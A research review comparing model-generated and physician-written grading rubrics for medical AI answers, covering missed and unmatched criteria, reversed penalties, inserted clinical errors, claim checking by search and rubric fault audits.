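Researchers usually judge a generated rubric by comparing it with an expert's rubric for the same question. A *missed criterion* is an expert criterion that no generated criterion matches. An *unmatched criterion* is a generated criterion that matches none of the expert's. Suppose a physician writes ten criteria, a model writes eight, and five of the model's criteria each match a different one of the physician's. The missed rate is then 5/10, or 50%, and the unmatched rate is 3/8, or 37.5%.

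### How similar is similar enough?

Two authors rarely word a criterion identically, so someone has to decide what counts as a match. Dhole (2026), in *RubricRAG*, gives each pair of criteria a similarity $s$ between 0 and 1 and sets a threshold $\tau$. For expert criteria $e_1, \dots, e_m$ and generated criteria $g_1, \dots, g_n$, the two rates are

$$\text{missed}(\tau) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}\left[\max_{j}\, s(e_i, g_j) < \tau\right]$$

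$$\text{unmatched}(\tau) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[\max_{i}\, s(e_i, g_j) < \tau\right]$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. The first formula counts an expert criterion as missed if its similarity to every generated criterion is below the threshold. The second counts a generated criterion as unmatched if its similarity to every expert criterion is below the threshold. Dhole calls these unmatched criteria "hallucinations", although some may be good criteria that the physician did not think of.

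Raising the threshold never lowers either rate and can raise them substantially. In *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer*, Skalnes, Price and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5 write rubrics for 105 HealthBench questions. Another model rated from 0 to 9 how similar each generated criterion was to each of the physicians' criteria. The table gives the unmatched rate at five thresholds, separately for generated criteria that GPT-5.6 Terra's answers met and those they did not.

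| Lowest rating that counts as a match | Unmatched, criteria the answers met | Unmatched, criteria the answers did not meet |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 8% |
| 3 | 31% | 41% |
| 5 | 59% | 70% |
| 7 | 78% | 87% |
| 9 | 97% | 98% |

A researcher could use the same rubrics to report that nearly all of the generated criteria match the physicians' or that hardly any do. The result depends partly on the instructions given to the model that judges the matches. Skalnes and colleagues tried three definitions of a match: both criteria measure the same thing, changing an answer to meet one would change the result on the other, or one logically implies the other. A combined measure of overlap, where 1 is a perfect match, was about 0.5 with the loosest definition and about 0.1 with the strictest.

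Model-generated criteria can also cover the same topic as an expert's criterion without including the expert's number. A criterion that requires "the correct dose" covers the same topic as one that requires 150 mEq, but only the second gives the grader the dose to check for. *FinAutoRubric* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) measured this difference on three financial tests. Five existing generators covered 47% to 95% of the experts' criteria when a match needed only the same requirement, but 13% to 46% when it also needed the same expected value.

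### RubricRAG

Dhole used Qwen3-14B, a fairly small model from 2025, to write rubrics for 300 randomly chosen HealthBench conversations. In one version, the model saw only the conversation and instructions to act as a physician writing criteria. In another, called RubricRAG, it also saw the rubrics physicians had written for 20 similar conversations. A search program selected these conversations from outside the test set.

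| Measure | Conversation only | With rubrics for similar conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Missed rate, threshold 0.2 | 56.4% | 41.2% |
| Unmatched rate, threshold 0.2 | 55.7% | 41.6% |
| Redundancy (pairs of generated criteria with a similarity above 0.2) | 12.6% | 17.0% |
| Correlation with scores from the physicians' rubrics | 0.426 | 0.545 |

The borrowed rubrics reduced both kinds of mismatch but made the generated criteria repeat one another more. At a threshold of 0.1, the unmatched rates were only 8.7% and 3.1%.

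Dhole does not say which similarity measure produced these rates, but it was probably word overlap. When a language model rated similarity of meaning instead, the best matches averaged about 0.5, so it is unlikely that more than half the criteria would fall below 0.2 on that scale. Word overlap can count a criterion as missed because the model wrote "hospital" where the physician wrote "facility". It can also exaggerate the benefit of showing the model physicians' rubrics, since the model may copy their phrasing. One measure of shared wording rose 40%, from 0.192 to 0.269, while the rating for meaning rose only 9%, from 0.521 to 0.567.

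The correlation is less sensitive to wording. For each conversation, a small AI grader scored a physician's reply with both the generated and the physicians' rubric, and Dhole compared how the two sets of scores ranked the replies. A correlation of 1 would mean identical rankings, and 0 would mean no relationship. Showing the model randomly chosen examples raised the correlation from 0.426 to 0.466, while showing it similar conversations raised it to 0.545, so similarity accounted for most of the improvement. The model wrote the rubric without reasoning first in the 0.545 version, and the correlation was 0.495 with reasoning.

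Dhole also trained the model directly on physicians' rubrics. The resulting criteria shared more words with the physicians' criteria than those the model wrote from the conversation alone, but they were less similar in meaning (0.481), and the correlation was 0.457. The model seems to have learned the physicians' phrasing better than the content of their criteria.

In another test, the grader used each rubric to choose between a physician's reply and a deliberately poor one. It chose the physician's reply more often with RubricRAG's rubrics than with rubrics written from the conversation alone. However, when Skalnes and colleagues repeated this kind of test, the grader chose the physician's reply only about 60% of the time even with the physicians' own rubrics. So a generated rubric is not necessarily wrong if it leads the grader to choose the other reply.

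### A woman in labour at a rural health post

A HealthBench user in labour at a small rural health post without advanced equipment or a surgery unit asks what to do if there are complications. The table compares the physicians' 14 criteria, in shortened form, with the closest criteria in the rubric that Qwen3-14B wrote from the conversation alone. The last column grades an invented answer, which tells her that the staff will arrange an urgent transfer, explains how to get transport and whom to call, and advises her to follow the staff's guidance while she waits. The answer also names common complications and warning signs, takes account of the limited resources, stresses that time is critical, and tells her to ask for a transfer if she is unsure.

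| Physicians' criterion | Points | Closest generated criterion | Invented answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff will arrange an urgent transfer if complications arise | +10 | Immediate transfer (+5) | met |
| Arrange transport with the staff and follow their guidance | +10 | Steps for arranging transport (+3) | met |
| Names common complications, such as breech position and cord prolapse | +8 | Warning signs, in part (+4) | met |
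| Considers limited resources and advises seeking emergency help | +8 | Contacting a referral centre (+3) | met |
| Lists serious warning signs | +9 | Warning signs (+4) | met |
| Stresses that time is critical | +9 | Does not downplay the urgency (−4) | met |
| Prolonged labour: fluids, walking, light pressure | +7 | none | not met |
| Cord prolapse: raise the hips, do not push the cord back | +7 | none | not met |
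| Heavy bleeding after birth: massage the uterus, cold packs, salty water | +7 | none | not met |
| Fails to advise calling for help and preparing for transfer | −10 | Immediate transfer (+5) | not met |
| Suggests cool compresses, light abdominal pressure or squatting for problems such as prolonged labour | −10 | none | not met |
| Suggests manoeuvres that she cannot perform on herself | −10 | none | not met |
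| Suggests unverified treatments, such as steam from boiled herbs | −10 | none | not met |
| Suggests pulling strongly on the baby's head | −10 | none | not met |

The generated rubric covers the advice to get to a better-equipped hospital, but it has no criterion for first aid, which accounts for 21 of the 75 positive points in the physicians' rubric. The physicians also penalize particular dangerous acts. The generated rubric instead has a general criterion about managing complications at home without professional care, and a grader would have to decide whether that includes pulling on the baby's head. The answer scores 54/75, or 0.72, on the physicians' rubric.

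The generated rubric has 17 positive points, and the answer earns all of them. But the other five criteria describe *good* behaviour and carry negative points:

| Generated criterion (shortened) | Points | Invented answer |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends immediate transfer | +5 | met |
| Lists warning signs | +4 | met |
| Gives steps for contacting emergency services or arranging transport | +3 | met |
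| Acknowledges uncertainty, for example "if you're unsure, seek transfer" | +2 | met |
| Includes guidance on contacting a referral centre | +3 | met |
| Avoids suggesting home management without professional care | −5 | met |
| Does not downplay the urgency | −4 | met |
| Avoids interventions that need unavailable equipment | −3 | met |
| Does not recommend waiting more than one or two hours | −3 | met |
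| Avoids definitive diagnoses without an assessment | −2 | met |
| **Score** | | **0/17 = 0** |

The criterion was presumably supposed to penalise answers that suggest home management, but it describes answers that avoid suggesting it. A grader who applies it literally therefore takes 5 points from a safe answer. If the answer also told the woman to treat heavy bleeding at home without telling the staff, it would no longer meet the criterion, and its score would rise to 5/17, or 0.29. A grader who read the criterion as penalising home management would give the original answer 17/17. The same answer can therefore score 0.72, 0 or 1.00.

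Reversed penalties, which deduct points for avoiding an error, may be common in model-written rubrics. The physicians' replies averaged 0.366 on the physicians' rubrics but −0.035 on rubrics that Qwen3-14B wrote from the conversation alone. Reversed penalties could explain the lower scores, although Dhole does not test this. Missed and unmatched rates may not reveal these reversals, because "avoids suggesting home treatment" and "suggests home treatment" are similar in wording and topic. A person reading the rubric would probably notice them, and newer models may make the mistake less often.

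The physicians' rubric has faults too. It gives 7 points for saying that light pressure may help in prolonged labour, but deducts 10 for suggesting light abdominal pressure to stimulate contractions. The physicians may have had different techniques in mind, but the rubric doesn't explain the difference.

When Qwen3-14B also saw physicians' rubrics for similar conversations, it wrote 12 criteria for this case, and only one had a reversed penalty. The new rubric covers practical preparation for transport, and its point values go up to 10, like those in the physicians' rubric. It still lacks instructions for cord prolapse or bleeding after birth, and it gives 7 points for recommending a birth plan, which is late advice for someone already in labour. However, it also penalises a "wait and see" approach, which is a useful addition because the physicians' rubric has no separate penalty for telling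 her to wait.

Dhole criticises the new rubric for repetition, but the physicians' rubric is just as repetitive. Dhole's objection is that several criteria in the new rubric reward or penalise the same advice about transfer. An answer without that advice would lose two 10-point rewards and incur a 10-point penalty, a difference of 30 points on a rubric with 57 positive points. Under the physicians' rubric, an answer that never mentioned getting help or transfer would lose 28 positive points and incur a 10-point penalty, a difference of 38 on a scale of 75. In the 105 questions Skalnes and colleagues studied, the physicians' rubrics were more redundant than those of all three models tested.

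### RubricBench

Model-generated criteria could differ from an expert's and still lead a grader to the right decision. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,147 pairs of answers for which people had already chosen the better one. AI graders picked the better answer with no rubric, with a rubric they had written themselves, or with one written by people. Random guessing would match the human choice half the time.

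| Grader | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

Most graders, including some much stronger than GPT-4o-mini, did about 27 percentage points better with human rubrics than with rubrics they wrote themselves. Both the graders and the human authors wrote their rubrics from the instruction alone.

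Poor grading by the model cannot explain the whole gap, because people also judged less accurately with Gemini's rubrics. Two human judges chose the better answer in 92% of 100 randomly selected pairs when they used the human rubrics, but in only 61% when they used Gemini's. Gemini's own accuracy fell from 83% to 54%. Zhang and colleagues give no human result without a rubric, so it is unclear whether Gemini's rubrics were merely unhelpful or led people to choose answers they would otherwise have rejected.

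These results provide little direct evidence about medicine, because the pairs cover general chat, programming, science and mathematics, instruction following, and safety. The nine annotators were practitioners and doctoral students with experience in evaluating language models. Two of them drafted each rubric separately and a senior reviewer combined the drafts, whereas most generated rubrics came from a single set of instructions to a model. Part of the gap may therefore come from the extra drafting and review rather than from human authorship.

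Zhang and colleagues also chose the pairs to be hard for automated judges. In many, the worse answer is at least one and a half times as long as the better one, more neatly formatted or more confident in tone. This explains how some graders could do worse than guessing. The selection may exaggerate the gap, because a model that favours polished answers may also write criteria that reward polish. Generated rubrics would probably do less badly on ordinary pairs.

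### Missing criteria or distracting ones?

The generated rubrics in RubricBench recovered between 26.3% and 53.8% of the human criteria, depending on the method, and missed the rest. Between 54.1% and 76.2% of the generated criteria matched no human criterion. The definition of a match was strict, requiring that practically every answer would either pass both criteria or fail both. A language model decided the matches, and it agreed with human annotators on 79% of a sample of 200.

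Missing criteria alone probably cannot explain the poor results. When Gemini-3-Flash received two randomly chosen criteria from each human rubric, it picked the better answer 75.4% of the time. A method called OpenRubric recovered 47.5% of the human criteria, which is usually two or three per rubric, since most human rubrics have four to six. But with OpenRubric's lists, Gemini-3-Flash was right only 58.1% of the time, barely more often than with no rubric. The other criteria on those lists, more than ten per rubric on average, may have outweighed the useful ones. Or OpenRubric may have recovered the obvious criteria, which both answers met, and missed those that distinguished them. Writing more criteria did not help, as Gemini-3-Flash's accuracy stayed near 57% even when it could draw on up to 32 generated rubrics.

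The published examples suggest that generated criteria tend to take a request at face value. In one example, a user asks for a program that converts every possible SQL database query into a format for another database, MongoDB. The human rubric requires the answer to say that this is unrealistic and to state which queries the program supports. The generated rubric requires a particular programming library that the user never mentioned. Using the generated rubric led the grader to reject the answer that was honest about its limits and accept a partial program presented as handling every query.

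Another user asks how much 120,000 in savings will produce over 30 years but gives no interest rate. The human rubric rewards asking for the rate. The generated rubric checks the arithmetic, so an answer that assumes 3% scores higher than one that asks for the rate. A third request is for a detailed description of a real singer's headless body, which the annotators considered explicit and fetishistic. The human rubric requires a refusal, while the generated one rewards providing the details. Across the safety category, graders chose correctly in 25% to 39% of pairs with their own rubrics and in 89% to 95% with human rubrics.

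The same could happen with the patient who does not name her tablets if the rubric rewards a confident list of side effects. Models can write criteria that require a response to ask for missing information, but they may need an explicit instruction to look for what is missing. The retrieval system that Chen, Maiga and colleagues built has a similar step for working out the user's needs.

### Does different mean worse?

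A second physician might also have missed 41% or 56% of the criteria, but RubricRAG, RubricBench and the study by Skalnes and colleagues do not report a comparison between experts. Zhang and colleagues may still have the data for one, because two annotators independently drafted each rubric. Zhao and colleagues may too, because they recorded which oncology fellow wrote each criterion for *PanCanBench*. Applying the two formulas to those separate drafts would provide the comparison with little extra work.

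When combining RubricBench's drafts, the senior reviewer kept only criteria on which there was consensus and removed those that seemed subjective or inessential. A generated rubric that misses one of the remaining criteria has therefore probably left out something important. A high unmatched rate is much weaker evidence of a fault, because the criteria the reviewer removed from a human draft would also have counted as unmatched.

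Most unmatched criteria in RubricBench seem to have some connection with the request. Zhang and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate how necessary individual criteria were, from 1 (irrelevant or invented) to 5. It gave a 1 to 17.9% of generated criteria and 10.1% of human ones, and the averages were close (3.68 and 3.83). More than half of the generated criteria match nothing, so many of these must have scored above 1. An AI's ratings are weak evidence, though, since it may have the same blind spots as the model that wrote the criteria.

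Ratings by human experts would be more convincing, especially if the experts did not know who had written each criterion. The Qworld paper reports that human experts validated the new criteria its generator produced for HealthBench. But experts tend to accept most finished criteria, so their approval alone is weak evidence.

Lee and colleagues ran a blind comparison of whole rubrics in finance. For each of 45 questions, three analysts saw an expert's rubric and a generated one and chose the one they would rather use for grading. Each analyst preferred the generated rubrics significantly more often. However, the analysts worked for the company that developed the generator, so they may have shared its ideas of a good rubric. The generator also follows general guidance from experts, and a second model checks every expected value, so the result doesn't apply to criteria that a model writes from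 a question alone. It does show that a rubric can differ from an expert's without other practitioners considering it worse.

### What a good answer still lacks

Skalnes and colleagues compared generated rubrics with physicians' rubrics without deciding which criteria match. They had GPT-5.6 Terra answer each of the 105 HealthBench questions, then edit its answer to meet every generated criterion while changing as little as possible. If the two rubrics have the same requirements, the edited answer should also meet more of the physicians' criteria than the original.

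Editing answers using model-generated rubrics hardly helped them meet the physicians' criteria. With Claude Opus 5's rubrics, the edited answers gained a net 11% of the physicians' criteria that the original answers had failed. With rubrics from Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the gain was too small to distinguish from zero. All three models are recent, so the limited overlap is not just a weakness of older models such as Qwen3-14B.

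Making answers worse affected their results on the physicians' criteria more than improving them did. When GPT-5.6 Terra edited its answers to fail every generated criterion, they also lost 55% to 70% of the physicians' criteria that they had previously met. Some of this loss may be due to length, since the answers shrank to 42% of the original on average. But the difference persisted when the model edited an answer for only one criterion at a time, which removed much less text. Editing an answer to meet a generated criterion it had failed left its results on the physicians' criteria unchanged for 82% to 87% of the generated criteria, while editing it to fail one it had met left them unchanged for only 47% to 57%.

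This is probably because models and physicians agree on the basics, which a strong model's answer already contains, but differ on what would improve that answer. A generated rubric for the woman in labour may catch an answer that omits transfer. The developer of a good model is less likely to learn from it that the answer should also explain how to position her if the cord comes out first.

Physicians and models each leave out much of what the other includes. When the model edited its answers to meet all the physicians' criteria, the answers met few of the generated criteria they had previously failed, and this gain was distinguishable from zero only for Qwen3.8-27B's rubrics. Editing the same answers to meet a second physician's rubric would show whether 11% is typical of any two authors or lower because one is a model.

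## Clinical errors that both kinds of criteria miss

Comparing a generated rubric with a physician's shows what each includes that the other leaves out, but it can't reveal a dangerous error that neither author thought of. To look for such errors, Farrow and colleagues at the University of Oxford took answers from a language model, inserted one clinical error into each, and checked whether the score fell. In their opening example, an answer with a hundredfold dose error scores almost the same as the safe original.

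### Inserting one error at a time

The study covers 13 types of error that earlier research had found in medical answers from language models. They include wrong doses, invented studies, advice to wait when the patient needs urgent care, and missed contraindications (recommending a treatment the patient must not have). The researchers revised the list after a panel of clinicians commented on it.

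OpenAI's o3 answered the questions. Two other models separately identified which errors could fit each answer, since a wrong dose can only be added to an answer that mentions a drug. If both agreed that an error fit, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite wrote it into the answer and left the rest unchanged. A program limited how much text could change, which for a wrong dose meant a few words or numbers. An AI judge then checked that the intended error was present, that it could plausibly affect diagnosis or treatment, and that the text still read smoothly. If an answer failed these checks, Gemini tried once more, and the researchers discarded the answer if it failed again.

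The model that inserted the errors did not see the rubric. Chen, Maiga and colleagues had tested their own generated rubrics with errors that a model wrote to contradict the rubric. That test was easier because a rubric is much more likely to expose such errors.

Twelve reviewers (five doctors, four medical students, two physiotherapists and a pharmacist) then judged whether the errors mattered. For each of 117 pairs of answers, two reviewers saw the change highlighted and said whether it could alter the patient's diagnosis or management. They answered yes in 80.3% of the 234 reviews. In one pair, the altered answer suggested aspirin instead of paracetamol or ibuprofen for what seemed to be a child's ear infection. The reviewers always answered yes for wrong doses, wrong thresholds (such as an incorrect blood-pressure target) and advice to wait, although they saw only nine pairs of each type.

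The two reviewers agreed on 69.2% of the pairs. They disagreed most about errors that add to or strengthen a claim without contradicting it. One altered answer, about hair transplants, cited an invented registry of more than 15,000 cases to support a figure that was already correct. A physiotherapist thought this would not change the patient's care, while a doctor thought it might persuade the patient to consent. The test of whether an error *could* change care is fairly easy to meet, but the reviewers' answers suggest that most of the edits changed more than the wording.

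### What happened to the scores

The researchers graded the original and the altered answer with the same rubric and the same grader. They summarised the results with the *paired AUROC*, which measures how often the better answer of a pair scores higher and counts ties as half. If $S(a_i)$ is the score of the original answer in pair $i$, and $S(b_i)$ the score of the altered one, then for $N$ pairs

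$$\text{paired AUROC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\mathbf{1}\left[S(a_i) > S(b_i)\right] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}\left[S(a_i) = S(b_i)\right]\right)$$

A value of 1 means the original always scored higher, and random scores would give 0.5. The table compares the two OpenAI tests with LiveMedBench, whose criteria Yan and colleagues generated from physicians' advice.

| | HealthBench | LiveMedBench | HealthBench Professional |
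|---|---|---|---|
| Author of the criteria | Physicians | Language model | Physicians |
| Criteria per question (average) | 11.5 | about 6 | 2.2 |
| Pairs of answers | 1,921 | 2,700 | 1,723 |
| Original scored higher | 31.1% | 16.1% | 7.0% |
| Scores tied | 57.7% | 76.6% | 89.2% |
| Altered answer scored higher | 11.2% | 7.3% | 3.7% |
| Paired AUROC | 0.599 | 0.544 | 0.516 |

Ties were the most common result on all three tests. The AUROC for HealthBench was 0.311 plus half the tie rate of 0.577, or about 0.60. The AUROC for HealthBench Professional was barely better than chance.

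Inconsistent grading probably explains many of the cases in which the altered answer scored higher. When GPT-4.1 regraded the same HealthBench answers on another day, the result changed for 13.1% of the pairs, for example from a tie to a win for the original. Some errors may also earn points, since an invented study could meet a criterion that requires evidence.

A better grader would help somewhat. Farrow and colleagues regraded a similar set of 2,039 HealthBench pairs with two newer models. The AUROC was 0.608 with GPT-4.1, 0.619 with GLM 5.2 and 0.656 with Gemini 3.1 Pro, and ties were still the most common result with each. Gemini was much better at penalising an unsupported extra diagnosis (0.780, against 0.512 for GPT-4.1), but all three graders were close to chance at penalising wrong thresholds (0.537 to 0.549).

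Errors were also easier to detect when the original answer came from OpenBioLLM-70B, a weak medical model, than when it came from o3 (0.664 versus 0.608). This is partly because o3 writes longer answers, and errors in longer answers were less likely to lower the score. If this pattern holds for newer models, rubrics may become less sensitive to mistakes as answers improve.

### Errors that a rubric writer can and cannot foresee

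The next table shows the paired AUROC for 12 of the 13 types of error. It omits failing to ask for necessary information, because HealthBench had only six pairs with that error. The last column uses the majority vote of three AI models on whether any criterion written for the question concerned the content that the error changed.

| Inserted error | HealthBench | LiveMedBench | No relevant criterion in HealthBench |
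|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to wait when the patient needs care | 0.846 | 0.680 | 24% |
| Wrong treatment | 0.774 | 0.665 | 45% |
| Missed contraindication | 0.761 | 0.580 | 47% |
| Needless urgent referral | 0.675 | 0.577 | 47% |
| Omission of an important step | 0.615 | 0.551 | 35% |
| Wrong diagnosis | 0.593 | 0.591 | 41% |
| Conclusion applied too broadly | 0.552 | 0.506 | 64% |
| Wrong dose | 0.541 | 0.512 | 72% |
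| Overconfidence | 0.541 | 0.497 | 79% |
| Unsupported extra diagnosis | 0.524 | 0.497 | 80% |
| Wrong threshold | 0.518 | 0.517 | 88% |
| Invented evidence | 0.516 | 0.501 | 95% |

On HealthBench, the original answer won most pairs for only the first three error types. The order of difficulty of the errors was also similar under the physicians' and the generated criteria. Kendall's tau, which measures agreement between two rankings from −1 (reversed) to 1 (identical), was 0.687. This is good evidence that the two kinds of criteria miss many of the same errors.

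Both kinds of criteria miss these errors more because they are written in advance than because of who writes them. A physician or a model reading a question about chest pain can foresee an answer that fails to send the patient to hospital, but not every number that an answer might contain. In one of the study's examples, the error changes a blood-pressure target from 130/80 to 135/85, and only a criterion that states the right target would catch it. If the answer also mentions a second drug that the rubric's author never considered, no criterion will give that drug's correct dose.

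False additions are even harder to catch, because a rubric would have to list every disease the patient does not have and every study that does not exist. Negative criteria deduct points only for the errors they describe, so a response loses no points for any other error.

Farrow and colleagues conclude that the main limitation is coverage, meaning whether any criterion concerns the fact that the error changed. Yet both answers often received the same mark even on relevant criteria. When each criterion was judged separately, the AUROC was 0.609 for relevant criteria, 0.541 for HealthBench's consensus criteria and 0.508 for unrelated ones. For wrong doses, the researchers counted any criterion that referred to the drug as relevant, so some of these criteria may not have stated a dose.

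Longer rubrics were not reliably better. The AUROC was 0.573 for HealthBench questions with 2 to 6 criteria, 0.638 for those with about 10 to 13, and 0.597 for those with the longest rubrics, which had up to 31. Additional criteria reduced the number of ties, but some of the comparisons that were no longer tied favoured the altered answer.

The researchers also added a general criterion for each of the 13 types, with a penalty of 7 points. GPT-4.1 applied the right penalty to 90.6% of the answers with invented evidence, but to only 30.8% of those with a wrong dose and 16.7% of those with a wrong threshold. It also penalised real evidence. When the researchers replaced the invented studies in 30 answers with real ones published after 2024, GPT-4.1 still marked the evidence as fabricated in 29, sometimes on the grounds that the date was in the future. It made the same mistake in 8 of 10 answers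 that cited older real studies. GPT-4.1 seems to have penalised citations in general, so using the criterion in training could teach a model to stop citing research.

### Why the benchmarks cannot settle who writes better criteria

LiveMedBench's generated criteria did worse than one set of physicians' criteria and better than the other. The three tests also differ in their questions, number of criteria and proportions of inserted errors, so this result doesn't show that authorship makes little difference. GPT-5.4 graded HealthBench Professional, while GPT-4.1 graded the other two. The researchers used only LiveMedBench's English cases and oversampled emergencies, which made up 15.3% of the sample but 3.1% of the English cases.

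These differences matter, because the largest gap in AUROC (0.083) is between the two tests that physicians wrote. HealthBench Professional's rubrics are short, so they have few criteria that could concern the altered fact.

A direct comparison would keep the questions, answers, errors and grader the same and change only the rubric. Several research groups have already generated rubrics for HealthBench questions, so they could grade Farrow and colleagues' pairs with both expert-written and model-generated rubrics. Revised rubrics would be worth including too.

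### Generated rubrics with the facts supplied

Farrow and colleagues tested generated rubrics separately on MedHallu, a collection of medical research questions. Each question has one correct answer and one *hallucinated* answer, a convincing but false one written by a language model. MedHallu's developers classed each false answer as easy, medium or hard by how many of three strong models failed to detect it.

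The researchers used 490 pairs and three kinds of rubric. For the first, they wrote a single list of 12 general criteria, such as medical accuracy. The other two came from the methods in *OpenRubrics*, whose criteria are fairly general, and *RubricHub*, whose criteria name specific facts. The table gives the paired AUROC for each grader.

| Rubric | Criteria per question (average) | Qwen3-14B | Llama3-70B | GPT-4.1 |
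|---|---|---|---|---|
| One general list | 12 | 0.583 | 0.649 | 0.794 |
| *OpenRubrics* | 8.4 | 0.626 | 0.658 | 0.669 |
| *RubricHub* | 28.8 | 0.785 | 0.817 | 0.826 |

With GPT-4.1 as the grader, the general list worked better than the *OpenRubrics* criteria and nearly as well as the *RubricHub* criteria. GPT-4.1 evidently had enough medical knowledge to judge many of the answers without being told what to look for. But on the hard pairs, its AUROC was only 0.641 with the general list, compared with 0.792 with *RubricHub*. Qwen3-14B, the weakest grader, did worse than chance on the hard pairs with the general list (0.397), so it tended to score the false answer higher.

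An AI model classified 79% of *RubricHub*'s criteria for the hard pairs as checks of a specific fact. Removing these lowered GPT-4.1's AUROC from 0.792 to 0.662 and raised ties from 3.6% to 39%. Deleting four-fifths of any rubric would probably produce more ties, but the kind of criterion also mattered. When at least one of the two answers met a criterion, a fact-checking criterion was about twice as likely as other criteria to separate them.

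*RubricHub* also had an unusual advantage, because the researchers gave it most of the abstract of the paper behind each question. A small program that only checked whether the abstract supported each answer did nearly as well on the hard pairs as the rubrics. Patients' questions do not come with text that answers them, so *RubricHub* would probably do worse on those. No experts wrote rubrics for individual MedHallu questions, so this test cannot show whether expert-written rubrics would have done better.

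### Checking claims against search results

Since a rubric cannot list every fact in advance, Farrow and colleagues tried checking the facts in each answer after it was written. They used 380 HealthBench pairs in which the original and altered answers had tied. GPT-4.1 split each answer into claims, wrote a Google search for each claim, and decided whether the results supported it. The researchers left out errors that remove text, because an omission leaves no claim to check.

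GPT-4.1 picked out the inserted error as a claim in 88.7% of the altered answers and marked it as unsupported in 87.5% of those, so it caught about 78% of all the errors. It did especially well on wrong doses, invented evidence and extra diagnoses, which the rubrics had mostly missed. The same model had graded these answers with the rubrics, but this time it checked every claim against search results.

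However, GPT-4.1 also marked claims as unsupported in 55.3% of the original answers. No one had verified those answers, so some of the flagged claims may have been real mistakes by o3, while others may have been true claims that a quick web search failed to confirm. A check that flags more than half of ordinary answers would be a poor basis for deducting points automatically, though it could show a clinician which claims to verify first. The researchers suggest searching a collection of clinical documents instead of the open web, but they found the method they had in mind too expensive to test.

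Checking an answer's claims by search can show that a stated dose is wrong, but it won't show that the answer should have told the patient to call an ambulance. A rubric can catch that omission if one of its criteria requires the advice.

### Looking for gaps by reading the rubric

Reviewers can also find gaps by reading a rubric and asking what is missing, without altering any answers. *RIFT* (Qi, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) lists eight common rubric faults for this purpose. Three experts revised the list while labelling 85 rubrics, and in a final round they agreed on 87% of the labels. The table compares human-written and model-generated rubrics on six of the faults.

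| Fault | Human-written rubrics | Generated rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| No criterion for something a good answer needs | 47.4% | 36.7% |
| Wrong or needlessly strict requirement | 63.2% | 20.0% |
| Subjective wording | 52.6% | 86.7% |
| Several requirements in one criterion | 26.3% | 60.0% |
| Similar scores for answers of different quality | 21.1% | 40.0% |
| High score possible without a better answer | 0.0% | 13.3% |

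The other two faults, repeated criteria and facts without enough detail to check them, were about equally common in both groups. Qi and colleagues conclude that generated rubrics tend to be broad but vague, and that human ones are more precise but sometimes too rigid. They recommend having a model draft the criteria and an expert correct them.

The difference in missing criteria could easily be chance, since the percentages fit 9 of 19 human-written rubrics and 11 of 30 generated ones. The difference in strictness is less likely to be chance, but it may come from the tasks rather than from who wrote the rubrics. The human-written rubrics came from tests of following instructions and doing research, while the generated ones came from collections with other tasks. None of the five collections is a medical benchmark.

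Dixit and Hosseini looked for the same eight faults in HealthBench Professional, using AI judges instead of experts. GPT-5.4 flagged the physicians' rubric as lacking a necessary criterion in 97.7% of the 525 conversations, and a majority of five judges did so in 89.1%. Taken literally, this means physicians left out something important in nearly every rubric.

The judges disagreed so much that these figures call for great caution. Their average Cohen's kappa was between 0.08 and 0.30, depending on the fault. One judge thought 1.6% of the rubrics would let an answer score highly without being better, while another put it at 41.9%. Estimates of how many rubrics give similar scores to answers of different quality ranged from 12.4% to 89.7%. The same models agreed far better when they applied criteria to answers (0.74 to 0.88), so they could interpret the criteria consistently but had no common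 standard for deciding which were faulty.

A majority vote does not remove a bias that the judges share. Because the rubrics are so short, a judge can nearly always name something else that the question implies, but the physician may have left it out because every competent answer would include it. Experts did not check the judges' verdicts on HealthBench Professional. Qi and colleagues compared GPT-5.2's labels for missing criteria with those of experts on rubrics from outside medicine, and found a moderate match (an F1 score of 0.686, where 1 is perfect).

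Dixit and Hosseini also examined MentalHealthBench, a set of 1,215 mental-health conversations with 5,262 expert-written criteria. One judge, GLM-5.3 Flash, reported a missing criterion in 64.0% of the conversations. In a sample of 200, GLM-5.3 Flash reported one in 65.5% and Qwen3.8 27B in 60.0%, but both judges reported one in only 49.0%. These rates are lower than on HealthBench Professional, possibly because the rubrics are about twice as long or because the judges were different.

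Physicians could test the 89.1% figure by reviewing a sample of the criteria that the judges considered missing and deciding which ones a good answer needs. Until they do, the inserted errors are stronger evidence of gaps in expert-written rubrics, because the researchers knew what they had changed in each answer and clinicians had judged a sample of the changes.

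## Whether authorship changes rankings and trained models

A model-generated rubric can miss half of a physician's criteria and still rank the same system first. A hospital choosing between two systems would then make the same choice with the cheaper rubric. However, the two rubrics may produce different models when used as rewards in training.

### Ranking notes on the same consultation

Canvas Medical, an American company that makes software for health records, compared rankings in *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation*. Its product Hyperscribe turns a recording of a consultation into entries in the patient's chart. The company tested seven versions of Hyperscribe on 823 cases, 736 from real consultations and 87 synthetic. Each version wrote ten notes per case, half with OpenAI models and half with Anthropic models. An AI grader then scored every note with three rubrics, two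 by different clinicians and one by OpenAI's o3.

Clinicians picked the best and the worst of three to five notes before writing any criteria, and their finished rubrics had to reproduce that preference in all three grading runs. If $S(n, j)$ is the score of note $n$ in run $j$, the test was

$$\max_j S(n_{\text{worst}}, j) < \min_j S(n_{\text{best}}, j)$$

A rubric would fail the test if the best note scored 88, 90 and 91 and the worst scored 60, 64 and 89, because the worst note's highest score is above the best note's lowest. The test explains much of the wide gap between best and worst notes that the study reports (a median of 82.9%), since it had already removed rubrics without a consistent gap.

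o3 received the same transcript and chart and wrote four to six criteria per case. Its rubrics did not have to pass the test.

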